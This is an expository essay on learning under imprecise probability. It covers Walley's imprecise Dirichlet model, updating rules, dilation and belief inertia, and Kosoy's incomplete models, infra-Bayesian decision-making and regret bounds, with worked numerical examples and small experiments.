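The best-known method for count data is the imprecise Dirichlet model. *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (Walley, 1996) presents it as a way to predict the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag whose contents are completely unknown.

The model builds on an ordinary Bayesian device, which is to express a prior opinion as imaginary observations. Suppose a forecaster starts with s imaginary trials, a share t of which were failures. After k failures in n real trials, the forecaster pools the real and imaginary trials, and the probability of failure on the next trial is

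(k + st)/(n + s).

Priors of this kind are Dirichlet distributions, or Beta distributions when there are only two outcomes. A precise forecaster has to pick a value for t. Walley's model fixes s and keeps every t between 0 and 1. The lowest forecast treats all the imaginary trials as successes and the highest treats them all as failures, so the interval runs

from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2, it narrows like this:

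| Failures observed | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 0 | 1 |
| 3 in 10 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 30 in 100 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 300 in 1,000 | 0.299 | 0.301 |

The width is s/(n + s), whatever the number of failures, and the observed share always lies inside the interval.

Walley wanted forecasts that do not depend on how someone groups the outcomes. Suppose six draws from the bag give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary marble for each outcome on a list of possible outcomes. The probability that the next marble is red is 2/9 if the list is "red", "blue" and "green", but 2/8 if it is "red" and "not red". Nobody knows which colours are in the bag, so neither list is the right one. With s = 2, Walley's model gives the interval 1/8 to 3/8 for both lists.

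The model assumes that the order of the observations carries no information, so it would fail on the device whose runs of red and green keep doubling in length.

The same data can also give a narrow interval for one question and a very wide one for another. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives an example with 100 trials and no failures. With s = 1, the probability of failure on the next trial is between 0 and about 0.01, but the probability that the long-run failure rate is above one in a thousand is between 0 and 0.905. The trials provide almost no information about whether the rate is above one in a thousand, and a safety case that quoted only the first interval would hide this.

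### Choosing s

The number s sets how slowly the interval narrows as evidence comes in. It equals the number of observations needed to halve the interval's initial width, so with s = 2 the width falls from 1 to one half after two observations. As s approaches 0, the model becomes overconfident, and a single red marble makes it practically certain that every marble is red. As s grows without limit, observations no longer narrow the interval.

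The builder has to choose s, because the data don't determine it. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports Walley's advice to fix it between 1 and 2, partly so that the interval contains the estimates from the standard "ignorant" priors. With two outcomes, s = 2 is just large enough to include the estimate from Laplace's prior. Bernard adds that s = 1 reproduces the classical confidence limits for the next observation and that s = 2 looks better when there are many categories, but he considers the choice unsettled.

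Those values can be far too small for rare events. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) deals with failures that affect several components at once. Experts have prior knowledge about these failures, and many categories have a count of zero. Suppose an engineer expects 1% of failures to be severe, and none of the next 38 are. With s = 2, the formula cuts the estimate to 0.02/40, or 0.05%. But if the true share were 1%, a run of 38 failures would include no severe ones about 68% of the time, so the data are very weak evidence against the engineer's figure.

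To choose s, a builder can ask the engineer how many failures, none of them severe, would halve the estimate. The answer is s, because the formula halves the estimate when n = s. Experts can also narrow the range of t. If they are unsure of s, they can give a range for it too, and the interval then widens when the data contradict them. For example, suppose t is between 0.1 and 0.2 and s is between 1 and 10. One failure in 10 trials agrees with the experts and gives an interval of 0.10 to 0.15, while eight in 10 gives 0.45 to 0.75. The wider interval is a useful warning that a fixed s with a fixed range of t does not provide.

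### Updating every member, or only the plausible ones

Walley's model updates its set of probabilities by the *generalised Bayes rule*, which applies ordinary Bayesian updating to every distribution in the set that gave the evidence a positive probability and keeps all the results. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) derives this member-by-member updating from a few postulates, including that learning B and then C must lead to the same set as learning both at once.

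This rule is cautious, and *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves that the rule's intervals always contain those from two rival rules. The rule's weakness is that it never discards a distribution for predicting badly unless the evidence was strictly impossible under that distribution.

That weakness can stop the model from learning when observations contain errors. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) considers a medical test used to estimate how common a disease is. It proves that if the test has any chance of a false positive and any chance of a false negative, however small, the imprecise Dirichlet model's interval stays at 0 to 1 no matter how much data arrives. The set contains priors under which it is almost certain that nobody is ill. One positive result from a perfect test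 would refute those priors, but if the test can err, every positive result can be explained as a mistake. Statisticians routinely ignore a tiny error rate in ordinary Bayesian work because it barely changes the answer, but in this model it determines whether the system can learn at all. A builder with noisy labels therefore has to leave out the extreme priors, for instance by keeping t between 0.01 and 0.99, or use a different updating rule.

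Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, studies such a rule. It compares the probability that each distribution p gave to the evidence E, known as its likelihood, with the highest likelihood in the set. The rule keeps p only if

p(E) ≥ α × (the highest likelihood in the set),

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. It then updates the distributions that remain in the usual way. As α approaches 0, the result approaches that of the generalised Bayes rule.

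Cattaneo compares the two rules on nine trials with seven reported successes, using Walley's model with s = 1. Each report may be wrong with a small probability. The table shows the lower probability of success on a tenth trial, with α = 0.01 for the cut-off.

| Chance that a report is wrong | Generalised Bayes rule | Likelihood cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.701 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.704 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.718 |
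| 10% | 0 | 0.727 |

With a 1% error rate, a prior that is all but certain of failure gives 7 reported successes a probability of less than one in a trillion, while the best prior in the set gives them about 9%. The cut-off removes the first kind, and the generalised Bayes rule keeps it. (The last column rises slowly because errors pull reported rates towards one half, so the true rate is probably higher than the reported one.)

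The first difficulty with the cut-off is choosing α. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), which applies the idea to neural networks, gives the example of a fair coin that lands heads 6 times in 10. If the set starts with every possible chance of heads, a cut-off of 0.9 keeps only those between about 0.53 and 0.67, which excludes the true value of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.1 keeps everything from about 0.27 to 0.87.

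The order in which data arrive can also affect which hypotheses a system keeps. Suppose hypothesis A gives one batch of data a probability of 0.9 and a second, independent batch 0.1, while hypothesis B does the reverse. With a cut-off of 0.2, a system that processes the batches one at a time discards B after the first, or A if the batches arrive in the opposite order. A system that processes both at once assigns the hypotheses equal likelihood and keeps both. Cattaneo proposes storing each distribution's likelihood as part of the model, so that the system can apply the cut-off to the whole record each time it forecasts, without permanently deleting any distribution.

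The rule also gives up some consistency between forecasts made before and after the evidence. Suppose a device has an unknown, fixed chance of showing red, and the cut-off is 0.8. After a red light, the system keeps chances of 0.8 and above, and after a green light it keeps chances of 0.2 and below. Whichever colour comes first, it will then pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the second colour matches the first. Before the first press it would pay only 50 cents for the same ticket, because the ticket is worth 50 cents if the chance of red is even. *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* accepts a weaker notion of coherence so that the system can learn.

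Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, doubt that the benefits of the cut-off outweigh its drawbacks. They simulate players who watch four tosses of a coin with unknown bias, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain, and repeat this 1,000 times with the same coin. They conclude that the cut-off has problems with representing ignorance, coherence and winnings. A precise player who starts with a flat prior did at least as well as any other player tried in this or earlier studies. That player's forecast, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is the midpoint of Walley's interval with s = 2. The task suits precise forecasts because the tosses are independent, the bias never changes and only winnings count. In those conditions, a builder has little reason to use anything more elaborate than a precise forecast.

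### Evidence that widens the range

Someone tosses a fair coin X and a second coin Y, whose chance of heads, y, is completely unknown. The tosses are independent. The credal set contains one distribution for each y from 0 to 1, and every distribution gives X exactly a 1/2 probability of heads. The person then reports only that the coins match.

1. The probability that both coins are heads is ½ × y.
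2. The probability that both are tails is ½ × (1 − y).
3. The probability of a match is the sum of these, which is ½ whatever y is.
4. Given a match, the probability that X is heads is therefore (½ × y)/½ = y.

Since y can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads for X widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range. If the report had been that the coins differ, the probability would have been 1 − y, which also covers the whole range. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. The likelihood cut-off cannot prevent it here because every distribution gave the report the same probability, 1/2.

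In 2010, the philosopher Roger White used dilation to object to credal sets. Suppose you know nothing about whether some statement is true. A friend who does know writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. The coin lands with the statement facing up. It therefore landed heads exactly if the statement is true, so your probability for heads widens from 50% to a range of 0 to 1. It seems bizarre to lose all confidence that a fair coin had a 50% chance of landing heads because of a sentence you can't evaluate. White also argues from the principle of Reflection, which says that your probability now should match the one you expect to have later. You know that your range will be 0 to 1 whichever sentence lands face up, so by that principle it should already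 be 0 to 1 before the toss.

Defenders reply that the report is irrelevant only if y is exactly one half. If y is 0.9, a match is good evidence that X is heads, and if y is 0.1, it is equally good evidence for tails. Someone who does not know y cannot tell whether a match favors heads or tails. Each distribution also satisfies Reflection, since its updated probability of heads is y half the time and 1 − y the other half, which averages to one half.

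The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher James Joyce and several others with noting that the two reports lead to the same interval but different sets. For example, the distribution with y = 0.9 gives X a 0.9 probability of heads after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch. If the system later learns that Y landed heads, it can conclude that X is heads in the first case and tails in the second. White's argument treats the interval as the whole state of belief, so it fails once the system keeps the full set.

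*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) reframes the example so that dilation looks natural. Before the toss, the probability that the coins match is exactly one half. Once you learn that the fair coin landed heads, a match means that Y landed heads, and nobody knows the chance of that. The original one half was precise because of the fair coin's symmetry and required no knowledge of Y, so a narrow interval does not prove that there is a lot of evidence behind it.

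Dilation still causes a practical problem. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if X is heads. Before the report, the ticket's expected value is 50 cents under every distribution in the set, so the system buys it. After either report, its lowest expected value across the set is 0, so a system that goes by the worst case refuses. By its own initial standards, the system would do better not to hear the report. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a precise Bayesian's decisions. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, notes that this theorem fails for imprecise forecasters, but defends them on the ground that they should still defer to what they would think if better informed.

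A builder can avoid this loss by choosing a plan before the evidence arrives. "Buy the ticket whatever the report" has an expected gain of 10 cents under every distribution in the set. (Updating with offsets, a method for incomplete models, keeps a record of what a plan would have earned had the evidence been different.)

Knowing a little about the second coin also helps. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* cites a theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman that dilation under the generalised Bayes rule can occur only if the set of probabilities allows the event and the evidence to be independent. If the builder can establish that y is between 0.6 and 0.9, independence is ruled out, and so is dilation. A match then moves the probability of heads for X to between 0.6 and 0.9, and a mismatch moves it to between 0.1 and 0.4. The forecast is still less precise than it was before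 the report, but a match now makes heads more likely and a mismatch makes it less likely.

### When no amount of data narrows the range

A builder who does not want to choose s might include every value of it. The set then contains every Beta prior, and no finite amount of data will narrow its range of forecasts. If a prior's imaginary counts are a for heads and b for tails, its forecast after k heads in n tosses is (a + k)/(a + b + n). For any number strictly between 0 and 1, some large enough a and b give exactly that forecast.

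Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000. A prior with 98,500 imaginary heads and 500 imaginary tails moves its forecast only from about 0.995 to 0.99. A prior with those counts reversed moves only from about 0.005 to 0.01. With enough flips, each of these forecasts would converge to the coin's true bias, but for any amount of data the set contains other priors whose forecasts have barely moved, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

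The same thing happens with two rival hypotheses if the builder refuses to give them prior weights. Evidence that favours the first by 99 to 1 raises its probability to 50% if the prior was 1%, but only to 1% if the prior was about one in 10,000. A set that contains every prior therefore yields every posterior. Bradley notes in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance* that a completely vacuous set also includes "anti-inductive" priors, on which one head makes a second head less likely, and comments: "If you're accommodating inductive sceptics, you can't expect to learn!"

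Joyce accepts inertia for a wholly unknown coin because "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about what data would show. Joyce also describes, without endorsing it, how people who want to learn could avoid inertia. They could exclude priors that rule out some range of biases, and require every prior to start at a moderate value, say between 0.1 and 0.9.

Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that this fails. After the same 500 heads in 1,000, a prior with 44,000 imaginary heads and 5,000 imaginary tails moves only from 0.898 to 0.89. It obeys both restrictions, and there is a prior like it for every value between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever the data. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of a to b instead, but that fails too, because the ratio only fixes where a prior starts, and this one satisfies a limit of 9 to 1. A prior is slow to change when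 the sum a + b, which is Walley's s, is large. If the builder caps that sum, the interval shrinks as data come in.

Vallinder's larger argument is against the view that a credal set should contain all and only the distributions the evidence leaves open. Before any evidence, that means almost every distribution, so the range for any factual claim starts at 0 to 1 and stays there unless the evidence logically proves or refutes the claim. To avoid this, people who hold the view must exclude some distributions without evidence against them, which is what they criticised precise Bayesians for doing. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the same dilemma. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that this inertia can make a forecast depend on whether the forecaster got the evidence before or after first thinking of a possibility.

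The replies mostly give up the strict rule about evidence. Walley regarded a vacuous result as the natural consequence of a vacuous start, and recommended sets that are nearly vacuous but can still learn. Susanna Rinard argues that a completely vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of credal sets, and Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, answers the puzzles about inertia and Reflection with requirements on the set as a whole instead of on each member. Vallinder would either admit that the starting set is partly a matter of choice or attach weights to its members and let evidence change those. (Adam Elga's well-known objection to credal sets is about betting, and so concerns decision rules.)

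According to Vallinder's argument, an interval forecaster must assume something to learn from counts. A builder can put the assumption into the set, as a limit on s, or into the updating rule, as a cut-off. With the set of all Beta priors and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a cut-off of 0.1 leaves an interval of about 0.47 to 0.53, while Walley's model with s = 2 gives 0.499 to 0.501. Before trusting either method, the builder can test it on simulated data with a known answer and a realistic rate of recording errors. If the interval is still close to 0 to 1 after thousands of observations, the set contains priors that the data cannot move.

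## Forecasting when every hypothesis is only partly right

A weather forecaster may have no good model of storms and still be right that nights are colder than days. If each of a learner's hypotheses has to describe all of the weather, every hypothesis is false, and the learner can lose the true part. An incomplete model avoids this by describing only what the learner can get right.

### A true rule inside an unpredictable sequence

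An endless sequence of bits might have arbitrary bits at odd positions (first, third, fifth and so on), chosen by a person or by a process too complex for the learner to simulate. Each bit at an even position repeats the one before it, so the sequence could begin 11 00 11 11 00. Nobody can reliably forecast the first bit of a pair, but a good forecaster should learn to predict the second with near certainty.

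An ordinary Bayesian learner can miss this rule even when one of its hypotheses includes it. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses. Under A, the first bit of each pair is a fair coin toss and the second copies it. Under B, every bit is 1 with 90% probability, independently of the others. Suppose also that 95 of the first 100 pairs are 11 and five are 00. B gives this record a probability more than 200 billion times as high as A does, because A predicts the odd bits badly. The learner settles on B and, whenever an odd bit is 0, gives a 90% probability that the next bit is 1, even though it is always 0. Adding a hypothesis with the right share of ones would fix this case, but no list of such additions covers every way the odd bits could behave.

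*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) models a rule separately from the rest of the data. It defines an incomplete model as a credal set of distributions over infinite sequences of observations. For the copying rule, the set contains every distribution under which each even bit is certain to match the bit before it. The set covers every possible way of generating the odd bits, including ways that no computer could simulate.

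Incomplete models can also constrain probabilities. If there are three possible observations, a model might require each to have a probability of at least 10%. Such a model describes any process seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time.

### Gamblers who bet on the rule

Kosoy's method treats the forecast as a price list in an imaginary betting market. If the forecast gives an event a 70% probability, a ticket that pays a dollar when the event happens costs 70 cents.

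1. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, who bet when the forecast violates the model. They can always find a suitable bet, because if a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, some bet at its prices has a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set.
2. Before each observation, the forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers as a group cannot make a net profit, whatever happens next. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.
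3. Since the group cannot profit and each gambler has a limited budget to lose, no single gambler can win an unlimited amount.
4. If a model is true, its gamblers profit on average whenever the forecast violates it. Their total profit is limited, so the violations must die away.

Suppose the first bit of a pair is 0, and a ticket that pays a dollar if the second bit is also 0 costs 70 cents. The gambler who follows the copying rule buys the ticket and collects the dollar. In a simplified market where a fixed pot of money passes between the gamblers, a gambler who started with 1% of the pot and staked everything on each pair at that price would own more than the whole pot after 13 pairs. That is impossible, so the price must rise. This gambler never bets on the odd bits and so loses nothing on them, whereas hypothesis A lost its weight because it had to predict them.

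The method comes from logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Kosoy's result, adds that incomplete models allow forecasts about environments at least as complex as the forecaster.

### How strong the convergence is

Kosoy's main theorem states that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list. The environment may do anything the true models allow, even react to the forecasts.

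"Converge" here means converge in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also known as the earth mover's distance. The distance between two forecasts is the largest gap between the expected values they give to the same test quantity. The test quantities must be bounded and change only slowly between similar sequences. For bits, Kosoy sets the distance between two futures at 1 if they differ at the next bit, ½ if they first differ one bit later, ¼ if they first differ two bits later, and so on. A first difference ten bits after the next one counts for about a thousandth. The builder's choice of scale determines how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable.

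The guarantee is weaker than the one for a Bayesian learner with the true hypothesis on its list. That learner's forecasts converge in total variation, which means that they become accurate for all events at once, including events that involve the entire future. Suppose instead that after n bits a forecaster gives every future pair an independent 1/n chance of a mismatch. For any particular pair that chance tends to zero, so the forecasts converge to the copying rule in Kosoy's metric. But infinitely many pairs are still to come, so the forecaster always gives probability zero to the rule holding forever, and its total variation distance from the rule stays at the maximum. The theorem also gives no speed of convergence, and Kosoy does not address how much computation the forecasts require.

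The forecaster outputs a single distribution, which is a further problem for a system that must admit what it does not know. The forecaster might give an odd bit a 60% chance of being 1 and the next even bit a 99% chance of matching it, and nothing in the output shows that only the second number has any support. A builder who wants to report "between 0 and 1" for the odd bits has to calculate those bounds from the models, and the theorem does not identify which models are true.

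### Choosing by the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, applies incomplete models to agents that act. Given a single incomplete model, the agent follows the maximin rule. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then picks the plan for which this is highest. If the true distribution is in the set, the chosen plan's expected reward is at least that high.

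Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that a maximin agent sometimes does best by choosing at random. For example, if nobody has ever switched on the device with a red and a green lamp, a bet on either colour might be certain to lose, but an agent that tosses a fair coin to pick the colour has a 50% chance of winning whatever the device does. A Bayesian agent never gains from randomising in this way.

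Infra-Bayesian agents give weights to their incomplete models, as a Bayesian gives weights to hypotheses, and apply the worst case only within each model. Without the weights, a disaster that could happen whatever the agent does, such as a meteor strike, would make every plan look equally bad. Suppose an agent gives 95% weight to a model of a game in which one option guarantees 0.6 and another guarantees 0.5, and 5% to a model in which anything can happen, including the meteor. The meteor model contributes zero to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. The options score 0.57 and 0.475, and the agent picks the first. If the builder had merged the two models into one set without weights, both options would have scored zero. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties the builder assigns weights to and which the builder leaves open.

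### Keeping plans consistent after evidence

A simple way to combine maximin with learning is to update the set by the generalised Bayes rule and then apply maximin again. This can make an agent abandon its own best plan. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then has to say "heads" or "tails". The reward depends on which of two worlds the agent is in, and the agent has no probabilities for them.

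| Coin | Answer | Reward in world A | Reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0.1 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, answering "tails" is at least as good as answering "heads" in both worlds, so the agent only has to decide what to say if it lands heads. Before the toss, the plan "always say tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in world A and 0.75 in world B. The plan "say what the coin shows" has an expected reward of 1 in world A but only 0.3 in world B. The agent therefore plans to say "tails" every time, because that guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5 rather than 0.3.

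The coin lands heads. If the agent now considers only the rewards still available, "heads" guarantees 0.1 and "tails" guarantees nothing, so it switches to "heads". It ends up following the plan with the lower overall guarantee because it ignored the high reward it would have received in world A if the coin had landed tails. That reward would have offset a poor result after heads in that world.

Infra-Bayesianism keeps that information by attaching a number, the offset, to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the pair as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is the offset. A plan with reward f then has the value

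λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

When evidence arrives, the agent removes the part of μ that the evidence rules out, but does not scale the rest back up to 1. It adds to b the expected reward the plan would have earned in the removed part. In the example, after the coin lands heads, half of each distribution is left, and the offset b is 0.5 for world A and 0.25 for world B.

| Answer after heads | Value in world A | Value in world B | Worst case |
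|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. (A final step rescales the whole set at once, which does not change the order of the options.)

Each distribution's weight also reflects how well it predicted the evidence. If a distribution gave the evidence a probability of 1%, its remaining weight is 0.01, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's next choice can change that distribution's value by at most 0.01. The generalised Bayes rule instead counts that distribution as much as one that gave the evidence a high probability.

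Offsets also prevent the loss that dilation can cause. An agent that uses them still buys the 40-cent ticket on the fair coin after hearing that the two coins match. An agent that refuses the ticket after a match, but planned to buy it after a mismatch, could lose 20 cents in expectation.

This consistency creates a problem for anyone who wants to publish forecasts, because the offset depends on the rewards and on what the agent would have done had the evidence been different. Two users with different stakes would therefore need different updates from the same evidence, and no single updated range of probabilities would serve both. The approach also needs a reason for an agent to defer to its earlier self, as does Bayes' rule. Part of the reason is that the guarantees in learning theory cover performance measured from the starting point, so an agent that departs from its original plan can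 lose them.

Maximin has another flaw that offsets do not repair. Suppose an agent receives a dollar with unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1, and then chooses between a button that pays another dollar and a button that pays nothing. Always pressing the good button has an expected value of 1 + p dollars. The absurd plan of pressing it only if the first dollar did not arrive is worth exactly one dollar whatever p is. In the worst case p is 0 and both plans yield one dollar, so maximin ranks them equally. An agent that has just received the first dollar may therefore give up the second, because its situation has probability zero in the worst case.

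If p were at least 0.01, always pressing the good button would guarantee $1.01, more than any other plan. The proposed repair, subagent perfect minimax, builds on this by giving every history that the model allows at least a tiny probability. It then finds the maximin plan and lets the tiny probabilities shrink to zero. Game theorists use a similar refinement to rule out strategies that are irrational in situations the players never expect to reach.

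### Learning a partial model while acting

An agent that starts with many incomplete models has to find out which are true while it earns rewards. The simplest setting is a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and sees only the result of that choice. In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. An adversary picks a distribution from that set in every round and may respond to everything the agent has done. Regret is the reward the agent could have guaranteed by knowing the credal sets from the start, minus what it earned.

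One of Kosoy's examples is a doctor who sets a patient's doses of several drugs each month. The patient may have symptoms A, B and C. Studies have established how the doses affect the probability of A and the probability of C given A and B, except for a few numbers specific to the patient. Symptom B depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. Standard bandit methods assume that each combination of doses has fixed chances of success, which is false here because of B. Adversarial bandit methods drop that assumption, but they need either few dose combinations or a regular relationship between dose and reward. An imprecise bandit algorithm can learn the patient's numbers for A and C while assuming the worst about B.

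Kosoy's algorithm keeps the set of hypotheses that fit the results so far and selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It then repeats that hypothesis's best arm until the average result narrows the set. The algorithm is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do under it. If the selected hypothesis is wrong in a way that lowers the reward, the results provide evidence against it.

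The regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so the average regret per round shrinks as 1/√N. If a clear gap separates the hypotheses, regret grows only as the logarithm of N. Both results are for credal sets defined by equations, such as "the average number of trips is exactly this". Inequalities can be far harder. Kosoy describes a family of problems that come close to having a single inequality over outcomes in D dimensions, and proves that every algorithm's regret on them grows at least about as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions that is N^0.9, so the agent learns very slowly.

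Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call a class of incomplete models learnable if some algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^p on every model in the class, for some p below 1. Whether a class is learnable depends mainly on how much reward an agent can lose while its observations still fail to separate the models. The class is learnable if that loss falls quickly enough as the observations become more informative and the agent has a good enough way to estimate outcomes.

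The estimates come from another betting market, with one bettor for each model. The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecast rewards are too high. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the actual reward is 0.8, and the forecast is 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor has no reason to bet against it, but an agent that relies on the forecast will get less reward than it expects.

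With a finite list of models, the market learns quickly. Appel and Kosoy measure each round's violation of a true model by a squared distance that ranges from 0 to 1. For 1,000 models, the violations total less than 10.6 with 95% probability, regardless of the number of rounds. Excess optimism disappears more slowly. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on it is about 0.04 per round after 10,000 rounds.

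An agent with low regret on every model also benefits from a favorable environment, as long as some model on its list describes what makes the environment favorable. If "red has at least a 60% chance" and "red has at least an 80% chance" are both on the list and both true, the agent ends up doing about as well as one that knew the stronger statement.

For linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy keep the √T rate of the 2024 result, but their regret bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the model class rather than to the square of that number. They also cover tasks with T separate episodes, each with H steps, S possible states and A possible actions. Here their bound grows as H√(S³AT), up to logarithms. The previous best bound grew as T^(2/3), which is worse in the long run but less sensitive to the number of states. If both bounds use the same scale of reward, and constants and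 logarithms are left out, the new bound is better only when T exceeds S⁷ × A. With ten states and five actions, that is 50 million episodes.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can reach the √T rate. Every episode in their setting also starts afresh, so a mistake can reduce reward but cannot ruin all later episodes. Their results therefore do not remove the need for a mentor where a single action may be fatal.

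### Predictions with several labels

Most of this theory concerns rewards, but one branch directly addresses how much a forecast should leave open. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lets the learner answer each question with a set of labels. Each hypothesis also specifies which labels are possible for each question. For example, physics limits where a car can be a second from now, but does not determine what the driver will do. Similarly, a Python file that begins "2=" must continue with another "=", whereas many symbols could follow "2==".

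An answer is overconfident if it leaves out the label that occurs, and underconfident if it includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. Both count as mistakes. A learner that always lists every label is never overconfident, but it is underconfident whenever the true hypothesis rules out a label.

Underconfidence is difficult to correct because the learner may never notice it. Suppose there are many switches, each with a light. The light on one special switch is always on, and the others can be on or off. If the learner answers "on or off" for the special switch, it makes a mistake, but it only sees a light that is on, which an ordinary switch might also show. To find out more, it has to risk answering "on", which is wrong whenever an ordinary switch's light is off.

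An adversary can exploit this by presenting each of 100 switches 100 times. If the learner always answers "on or off" for some switch, that switch may be the special one, in which case the learner has made 100 mistakes on it. If the learner answers "on" at least once for every switch, the adversary can make it wrong 99 times. Either way, it makes about 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the square root of the number of rounds.

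Kosoy proves that when the number of labels is finite, the number of mistakes over N rounds must stay below a fixed limit, grow roughly as √N, or equal N in the worst case, depending on the class of hypotheses. In ordinary online learning, where each question has a single right label, only the first and last are possible. With a finite list of |H| hypotheses, the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, which is also the most times a KWIK learner can stay silent. Unlike a KWIK learner, which learns when it stays silent, an ambiguous learner may learn nothing from its vague answers, however many it gives.

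These results assume that one of the set-valued hypotheses is true. According to Kosoy, early attempts to drop this assumption suggest that the classical methods do not carry over. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies the case where no hypothesis fits perfectly, but its learner gives one label at a time to questions with several correct answers.

### Tests on small problems

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, and stores only the corner points of each set of distributions and offsets. The learner behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits when given a single distribution over hypotheses and no further ambiguity.

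Their test of ambiguity has two arms whose chances of giving a reward can change every round. The first arm's chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It had a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents, but each of those agents put all its belief on one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with belief spread evenly over the allowed range would also pull the second arm. The test therefore shows that maximin gives a sensible answer without a prior, but not whether it does better than a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior.

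Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent left the dollar whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. It knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that rewards more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of this loss on each pull of that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm rewards more often, but none to whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the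 highest expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Maximin had a large advantage over a Bayesian who was badly wrong about the risk, but none over a Bayesian who was right. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. Pulling the worse arm 100 times in a safe world gives a regret of 40, so the infra-Bayesian agent gave up almost all of the possible gain. If the chance of disaster is 1% per pull, the trapped arm has the lower expected reward once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. A Bayesian who suspected danger but had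 no idea how common it was could therefore also have avoided the trap by setting that probability at 10%.

The experiments are much smaller than any real application. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large sets of hypotheses and neural networks as open problems. Their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The learning algorithms with √N guarantees come from separate work, and their theorems do not show that anyone can run them on problems of a useful size.

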